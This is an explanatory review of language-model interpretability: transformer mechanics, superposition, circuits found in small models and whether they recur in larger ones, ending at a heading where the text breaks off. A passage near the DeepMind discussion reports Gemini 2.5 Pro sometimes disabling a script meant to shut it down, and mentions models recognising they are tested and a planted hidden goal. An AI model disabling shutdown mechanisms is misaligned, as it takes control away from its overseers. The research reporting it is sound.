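# Interpretability in small and frontier language models: what linear probes and feature analysis can and cannot reveal

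## What researchers look at inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. It computes these probabilities through a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and anyone who has a copy of the model can record the intermediate results. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what information about the text these results carry, how the network arrives at them, and whether they affect the output. This work is necessary because the network learns its computations in training instead of having engineers write them by hand. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers it multiplies by, until its predictions improve, and researchers have to reconstruct the resulting method afterwards.

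Researchers have done much of their interpretability work on toy networks and on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The systems people now use and worry about are hundreds to tens of thousands of times larger.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. Most interpretability work follows the description of this design in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) gives the full equations.

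A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the text "The capital of France is", for example, the last token is "is". The model looks up this token in a table to get a list of numbers called its embedding. In GPT-2 small, the embedding has 768 entries, and the model adds to it a second list that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.

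Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel (12 in GPT-2 small). A head multiplies the stream at "is" by one learned matrix to get a query, and the stream at each position up to and including "is" by another to get a key. Each position's score is the dot product of its key and the query, divided by the square root of the head's width. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives weights that add up to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of the streams at those positions, multiplies it by two more matrices and adds the result to the stream at "is". If "France" received most of the weight, the stream at "is" now contains information about France.

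The second addition comes from the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also called the feed-forward layer), which processes each position separately. The layer consists of neurons, each of which computes *n* = *g*(*x* · *w*), where *x* is the residual stream, *w* is the neuron's list of input weights, and *g* is a non-linear function that pushes negative values to zero or close to it. The neuron then multiplies a second fixed list, its output weights, by *n* and adds the result to the stream. A neuron thus acts as a pattern detector, adding more of its output weights the better the stream matches *w*.

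After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model ranks "Paris" near the top. A model without any layers could only guess from the word "is". Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

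Because every component only adds to the residual stream, researchers can split the final score for "Paris" into a contribution from each head and each MLP layer, provided they treat the transformer's rescaling steps as fixed. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, in standard transformers, whatever a later layer uses has to pass through this stream. That makes the stream a natural place to take measurements, but many neurons share it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier neurons outnumber the stream's entries by a hundred to one.

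### Neurons, directions and features

An activation is any number or list of numbers that the network computes while processing an input, such as the 768 entries of the stream at "is" after layer 6. A neuron's activation is the single value *n* above. For example, one neuron's activation might be high on city names and near zero on everything else.

Researchers use the word "neuron" for these MLP units but not for entries of the residual stream. This is because one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect entry 300 to mean anything by itself. The function *g* acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons in the same way would generally change the model's behaviour. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore say that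 neurons have a "privileged basis", meaning that training somewhat favours lining concepts up with single neurons but does not guarantee it.

A combination of activations may be meaningful even when the individual activations are not. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of activations, and a single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on one unit. In the classic example from word embeddings, taking the list of numbers for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen", as if one direction tracked gender.

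A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the activations represent, such as "this text is in French". The term is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, which is too broad, and counting only properties that humans understand, which would exclude any that a network learned before people recognized them. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. It also assumes that a concept spread across several neurons in a small network would get its own neuron in a large enough one.

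Informally, the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode high-level concepts, or features, as directions, so that the strength of a concept is how far the activations extend along its direction. This is why so many methods in the field search for directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and the much larger Mistral 7B both represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has much support but is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues stress that finding a direction in one model does not guarantee finding it in another with different training data or a different architecture.

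Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

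In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

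The scheme works only if features are rarely active together. The arrows to a pentagon's corners are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1, while the readings are 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows and −0.81 along the two far ones. A non-linear filter that discards everything up to 0.31 recovers the right answer. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62. The filter then discards both active features and keeps the absent one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the requirement as far fewer features active at once than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

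A space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions has room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, so a model could represent a huge number of features. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that its researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a model's activations into features. Amodei believed that even a small model might hold a billion or more concepts, though that figure is a guess. The results from toy models are well supported for those models, but the researchers who found them called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

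A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one image-recognition network, for example, a unit that detects cars takes input from units that detect wheels and responds when the wheels are below the body of the car.

### How large the networks are, and who can open them

"Small model" here means a toy network or a language model with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The table compares some of these models. The Llama dimensions come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and those of the small Qwen model come from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The dimensions of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, come from its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Neuron counts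 are the number of layers multiplied by the MLP width, as in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Residual stream width | MLP neurons | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer attention-only toy | varies | 1 | hundreds | none | anyone |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 36,864 | anyone |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.87 billion | 24 | 1,024 | 86,016 | anyone |
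| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 2.3 million | anyone with the hardware |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 6.7 million | anyone with the hardware |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 | about 250 million | anyone with a great deal of hardware |
| Closed frontier models | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | usually only the developer |

Parameter count, neuron count and width do not grow in proportion. Llama 3.1 70B has about 560 times the parameters of GPT-2 small, but 62 times the neurons and only 11 times the width. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but a narrower residual stream than Llama 3.1 70B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain 896 alternative MLPs and send each token through only a few. Each token uses 104 billion of the parameters and about 5 million of the neurons.

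Outside researchers have to guess even the parameter count of a closed model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer it from how many obscure facts a model can recall, and an early version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. After removing ambiguous questions and changing one scoring rule, they got about 1.5 trillion, but they did not trust that figure either. Li agreed in reply that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

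Researchers began with small models partly because they hoped to understand them completely. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers of at most two layers and removed the MLPs because they had made little progress in understanding them. GPT-3, the large model of the day, had 96 layers, each with an MLP. Small models were also easier to run. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 small takes up about 250 megabytes and runs on a laptop, so a student can repeat an experiment thousands of times in an afternoon. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes for its parameters alone, and storing its residual stream takes about 70 times as much space per token as storing GPT-2 small's.

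Researchers also studied GPT-2 because it is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. Customers of a closed model send text and get text back, but cannot see the model's activations. Published findings about the insides of closed frontier models therefore come mostly from the companies that built them, and outsiders can rarely repeat the work.

That barrier is now lower. In a ranking from 1 September, cited in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), four closed models hold the top places and four open-weight models come directly below them. The report estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data, so a researcher who finds a feature in one of them usually cannot check what text produced it.

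### What changes when a model gets "bigger"

Researchers have studied the insides of smaller language models than the ones in daily use, so it is unclear whether circuits and features found in GPT-2 also exist in a model a thousand times its size. Some people hold that coherent concepts appear only in larger models, in which case the earlier work looked for them in the wrong models. Results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, are also hard to interpret. When a probe successfully predicts some property, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not represent it as a concept, and even if it does, it may not use it.

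Evidence on these questions tends to come from comparing models "by scale", but such comparisons usually change several things at once. Size (the number of parameters) and capability (what the model can do) have not always increased together. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) traced the growth from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, then found that the best models of late 2024 outperformed GPT-4 at perhaps a tenth to a quarter of its size. Erdil attributed this largely to training smaller models on more text and to distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large one's outputs.

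Li found the same split within open-weight models. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month, while recall of obscure facts did not improve. The two researchers who rechecked the work got the same recall result in every variation they tried. A 2026 model may therefore reason far better than a 2023 model of the same size while recalling no more facts. It is not obvious which of the two, reasoning or factual recall, should affect how clearly a model represents a concept.

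Training data alone can account for much of a model's improvement. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an architecture close to that of Llama 2 and credits the gains mainly to better data and more training. But architectures have also begun to depart from the textbook design. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five production models in which most of the layers that carry information between positions no longer use standard attention. They use recurrent or similar layers, which fold earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. One of the five, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, splits its residual stream into four parallel ones. In Kimi K3, each layer selects which earlier layers to draw on, so the stream is not a plain sum, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains. Moonshot replaced the attention mechanism in 24 of the model's 93 layers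 between July and November 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

A difference between GPT-2 small and a current large model could come from size, training text, architecture or the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Comparisons within one family, such as the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, hold the architecture and most of the training process fixed. They still cannot separate the effects of size and capability, because the larger models are also more capable. To separate them, researchers could compare models of the same size that were trained differently, such as the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

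## Circuits found in small networks, and whether they recur in large ones

If researchers could fully explain a small network, they would have something specific to look for in a larger one. They have come closest to a full explanation with networks that do a single task with known right answers, such as arithmetic.

### A transformer that adds on a circle

In modular addition, sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs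 rose to nearly 100%, so it must have learned some general way of adding.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the network's parameters that it treats numbers as angles. The sum 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock shows the steps:

1. The embedding turns each number into the cosine and sine of an angle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 becomes 90 degrees (cosine 0, sine 1).
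2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, and sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*. Here the cosine comes to 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the sine to −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These belong to an angle of 30 degrees, which is one o'clock.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output matrices compute cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is largest when *c* is right. Answer 1 scores 1, answers 0 and 2 score 0.87, and answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

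With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network therefore uses five circles and adds up their scores. Consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart, depending on the circle. All five scores peak at the right answer, but elsewhere they partly cancel. If the circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

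Several kinds of evidence support this account. A sum of five such cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a model's activations to see what changes. Removing the five circles reduced the network to guessing, while removing everything at other frequencies slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's scores with the formula reduced the error on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The explanation can therefore take the network's place, which no account of a full language model has come close to doing.

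### Twenty-six attention heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a real language model handles sentences such as "When Mary and John got home, John handed the keys to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The average gap between the two scores is 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

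To find the heads responsible, they ran the model on one of these sentences but replaced a single head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, letting the change reach only certain later components. If the gap shrank, that connection mattered. They worked backwards from the final scores and identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
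|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Find the same position by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") | The final "to" | Read that record and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
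| Name-mover heads | The final "to" | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover heads | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | The final "to" | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

The circuit therefore finds the repeated name, rules it out and outputs the other one. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the gap between the names stayed at 87% of its original size. They also predicted from this explanation that repeating both names would make the model err more often. When they repeated Mary's name by adding a sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admitted that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

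The account has gaps. Removing all three name-mover heads shrank the gap between the names by only 5%, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablation is therefore hard to interpret, since a component can matter even when removing it changes little. Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads whose removal would change the gap between the names differently in the circuit and in the whole model. For the worst sets, the two results differed by 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap, so the circuit must be missing something. They also did not explain the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer.

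Researchers still use this task to test new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the model gets some prompts wrong, and results can be compared with a known circuit.

### The same circuit in larger models of one family

Pythia is a family of open-weight models of different sizes, all trained on the same text, with copies saved throughout training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four simple tasks: the indirect-object task, matching a pronoun to a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each saved copy, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the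 model's performance.

Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm itself only for the indirect-object task. In every model with at least 160 million parameters, name-mover heads copied the right name and S-inhibition heads directed their attention, much as in GPT-2 small. To measure how closely a model followed the algorithm, they disabled the expected heads at each step and compared the effect with that of disabling every head that could have influenced the step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the full effect, and for more than 70% at the last step.

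The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began moving names after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion, but other heads continued to perform the task. The larger models' circuits also included duplicate-token heads, which the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked. In Pythia, heads of the same type as GPT-2's negative name movers had the opposite effect, helping with the task by lowering the score of the wrong name. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

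This is good evidence that a circuit found in a small model can be a useful guide to a larger one, but the test was easy. All the models came from one family, and Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can do. They thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer, would show a different pattern.

A finding can fail to carry over because the small model does not have the behaviour, because a larger model produces the same behaviour by a different computation, or because the method is impractical to apply to the larger model. There are examples of all three problems, and each needs a different remedy.

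### Behaviours that small models do not have

The 70-million-parameter Pythia never learned the indirect-object task, so it had no circuit to compare. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reported the same limit on another task. Four Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters got at least 92.9% of answers right, while the 70-million model got between 30% and 67%, and several measures of its circuits did not match those of the larger models.

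Small models can lack behaviours that users of large models take for granted. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a closed 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. It chose the right letter from four options 68% of the time. The 7-billion and 1-billion versions scored 26% and 25%, about what guessing would give. The 7-billion version reached 32% when scored on the text of the answer, so it had some of the knowledge but lacked the ability to turn an answer into a letter. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the cause was less the difficulty of the task than the rarity of multiple-choice questions in the training text. If so, the obstacle would be the data as much as the model's size, and a small model trained on more of these questions might learn the skill.

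Only the largest version of the model could reliably pick the right letter in multiple-choice questions, so researchers applied the methods developed on GPT-2 to that version. Out of 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. When the outputs of these 45 components were copied from one question into another, the model usually gave the first question's answer. Earlier heads move information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. There, the central group, called "correct letter" heads, uses this information to form a query that matches, say, the third label, and then copies that label to the output.

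Lieberum and colleagues then investigated what the query represents. They compressed the relevant queries and keys into three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions meant "*n*th item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should work equally well with other labels. But when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The representation therefore seems to depend partly on position in a list and partly on the particular letters A to D. The researchers also left most of the circuit leading up to these heads unmapped, and deliberately did not study how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct. With existing tools, they could find the important components in a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, but could not fully explain what information passed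 between them.

### Two networks that add in different ways

Networks that behave the same way may use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) returned to modular addition, this time modulo 59. They trained standard one-layer transformers and others that gave every position the same attention weight regardless of the input. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles. From this evidence alone, a researcher would probably have concluded that both used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

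The networks with constant attention used a different method, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which ordinary attention makes possible. The Pizza instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the halfway points for all pairs that add up to 1, such as 10 + 3 and 8 + 5, lie on the same line through the centre. The network can find the answer by working out which line the halfway point is on. This takes little more than absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily.

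The Clock and Pizza methods should produce different errors. On a 12-hour clock, the halfway point between two opposite numbers is the centre, where all the lines meet, so the Pizza method cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, each weak on different pairs, accuracy was 91.4%. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

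The method a network learned depended on how much its attention could vary and how wide its layers were. Wider networks were more likely to learn the Pizza, so changing a network's size can change its algorithm even when the task and accuracy stay the same. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The Clock correctly explains the network Nanda and colleagues analysed, but evidently not how transformers in general learn to add.

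### Induction heads and function-vector heads

The best-known component found in toy language models is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "Mrs Okafor" occurs early in a story, then at the next "Mrs" the head attends to the token that followed the first one and raises the score of "Okafor". The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has marked "Okafor" as the word that came after "Mrs". Elhage and colleagues discovered this pair of heads in two-layer transformers.

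A follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), argued that these heads also play a major part in large models' in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a capable model will answer "small". It cannot get this answer by copying an earlier word, because "small" is not in the prompt.

Other researchers then found heads, called function-vector heads, that seem better suited to in-context learning. Each outputs a list of numbers that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". To identify these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025). They then inserted this average while the model processed prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how much it raised the score of the right answer.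 They tested 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads could remove some function-vector heads by accident. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed up to 20% of the heads of one kind while protecting the strongest of the other kind, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

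Removing function-vector heads badly hurt accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing heads at random. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia they mattered about equally, so a study of that model alone would have given no reason to rank one above the other.

Size explains only part of the disagreement with the 2022 work, and Yin and Steinhardt attribute more of it to measurement. The earlier researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew. Induction heads do recur in larger models, but the claim that they are the main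 reason a large model can learn a task from a few examples has not held up.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, while none changed in the other direction. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the network learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit mostly by hand. Lieberum and colleagues worked the same way on Chinchilla and called the process very labour-intensive. Tigges and colleagues avoided much of this labour with an automated method that estimates the importance of every connection at once. The method does not need more passes through a larger network, but each pass takes more computation. Tigges and colleagues still left the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of their circuit search to save computing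 time. The method also gives up some accuracy for speed, and it cannot establish that a circuit contains everything relevant. Later work on production models has traced circuits between learned features instead of whole heads and layers, but this introduces its own errors.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) questions whether size is the main difficulty, comparing three Pythia models with three from the Qwen2.5 family. In Pythia, every attention head has its own keys and values. In Qwen2.5, several heads share one set, an arrangement called grouped-query attention that many current models use to save memory. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the performance on a task. The table gives the results. The facts tested were ones that all the models in a family knew.

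| Model | Indirect object | Repeating a random sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The numbers differ far more between the families than between sizes. Venkatesh concludes that attention-layer design predicts a circuit's concentration better than parameter count does, and that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to study than people assume.

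That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizer and training procedure, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only a pair of otherwise identical models could isolate the effect of attention. Some of the contrast may also come from the counting method, because disabling one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 7B disrupts seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Removing heads from other layers did no such harm, but nearly everything the model does could still depend on that first-layer head, in which case the experiment would have found a point of general failure rather than a circuit for recalling facts.

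Venkatesh's study also has smaller problems. Its text and table give different numbers for Qwen2.5 0.5B, so the model's entry for facts reads "1 or 8". The study reports no working induction heads in Pythia 160M, where Tigges and colleagues had found them in the indirect-object circuit. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that circuits always become more spread out as models grow, because even Pythia showed no steady increase on the indirect-object task.

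All of these comparisons used models with attention in every layer. Nobody has shown what happens to name-mover or induction heads in production models like those Ma and colleagues examined, where recurrent layers replace most of the attention.

### What it means for two circuits to be the same

Whether a circuit "recurs" depends on what has to match. Head 6 in layer 4 of one model has no natural counterpart in another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

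- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous-token head.
- **Configuration:** they have a similar geometry, for example in the space of weights or activations.

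Trott tested two of these, development and position, on heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained nine times from different random starting values. In all four sizes, such heads appeared after roughly 2 billion training tokens, and a single curve fitted to every run explained 95% of the variation in how strongly they attended to the previous token. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more sharply. The layer in which they appeared varied considerably, even between runs of the same model. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the study does not show that they all served the same purpose.

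Tigges and colleagues found a match in function, relations and development, but not in which heads performed the function. The basic copying function of induction heads recurs, but their contribution to a larger ability changes. Even several matches can mislead, since the Clock and Pizza networks do the same task and both arrange numbers in a circle, yet the computation in between is different. Trott regards function as the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same. Matching function is not enough to predict errors, because a Clock network performs well on the pairs where a Pizza network performs worst.

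### Which models are worth studying

Researchers value small networks partly because they can check their explanations. For modular addition, they can test an exact formula against the network and train hundreds of variants to see whether a result holds. Zhong and colleagues discovered the Pizza algorithm this way. Wang and colleagues compare GPT-2 small to biology's model organisms, species that scientists study closely because some of what they learn applies more widely. On this view, a method that cannot explain a one-layer network is unlikely to explain a network with a hundred layers.

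*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on a concrete task in a current model. The team had itself pursued full reverse-engineering, but was disappointed with how far such ambitious work had got. It also pointed out that recent models show behaviour that earlier ones did not, such as recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic could try to suppress that recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 only because the model showed it, so GPT-2 small could not have been used for the same experiment.

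In the essay, the team leaves toy models and GPT-2 small off its list of recommended settings because it is too easy to end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It does not say that everyone should abandon small models, but it asks for a stronger justification from anyone who uses them. It takes the same position on larger models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Yet the team also praises an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked others to find it, so it evidently sees value in studying a model where the answer is known. It doubts that an artificial setting will be informative without a clear link to a real problem.

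One of the team's own investigations shows why it now cares less about circuits. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team explained the behaviour without tracing a circuit, though it needed a model that resisted shutdown in order to study it.

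This argument is hard to answer for behaviour that only capable models show. Lieberum and colleagues could not have studied how Chinchilla picks an answer letter in a version that lacked this ability. The argument is weaker for testing whether a method gives correct explanations, and for simple operations such as copying a name, where Tigges and colleagues found much the same algorithm in models of very different sizes. Small models are also practical to train repeatedly. Trott compared nine training runs of each model to see which properties of a head were accidents of the random starting values. A company is unlikely to train nine copies of a frontier model for that purpose, so researchers may be unable to tell whether a circuit found in one is peculiar to that training run.

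## Whether larger networks have clearer concepts: the evidence from neurons

A small network may lack the capacity to form clear concepts, so it could be a poor guide to a large one even if the two share a circuit. If so, today's models should be easier to interpret than GPT-2.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, used to sketch this idea as a graph, which Hubinger (2019) describes in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The graph plots how easy a model is to interpret against how strong it is. The line starts high, because the coefficients of a linear regression are easy to read, and then drops. Olah's theory was that mid-strength models lack the capacity to express the right concepts and use confused approximations instead. Stronger models, in his view, have crisper concepts, so the line climbs until roughly human-level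 performance. Beyond that point, he expected concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people, so the line falls again.

Hubinger warned that this was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and suspected that the final drop would disappear if AI systems helped people inspect the model. The shape implies that interpretability stays useful up to human-level AI, though perhaps not far past it. People later called the dip the "valley of confused abstractions".

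The argument depends on four premises. Networks have to learn meaningful features. Middling models have to be unclear because they lack capacity. Up to human level, the most useful concepts for a task have to be ones that people share. Researchers also have to examine the right units, because a clear concept spread over many neurons will seem confused to someone who reads one neuron at a time.

The standard evidence that concepts become clearer as networks get stronger comes from image recognition. Olah found clearer concepts in InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, than in AlexNet, from 2012. InceptionV1 is the stronger network, but it is also the smaller one, with only 6.8 million parameters compared with about 60 million in AlexNet. Olah's claim was about strength, so restating it in terms of size changes it.

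Olah later played the graph down in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a post asking whether the graph applies to language models. Olah had made it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition, based on observations that Olah called neither rigorous nor systematic. In these observations, a network that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard to understand with one. Large convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image, are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still.

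Olah listed several possible explanations besides lack of capacity. The early networks may have overfitted, memorizing details of a small training set, which could produce features that make little sense to a person. The later networks may have had less superposition. The trend could also be peculiar to vision models, or to the ones Olah studied. Olah suspected a mixture of causes, and thought superposition was the main one in language models.

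### Early tests

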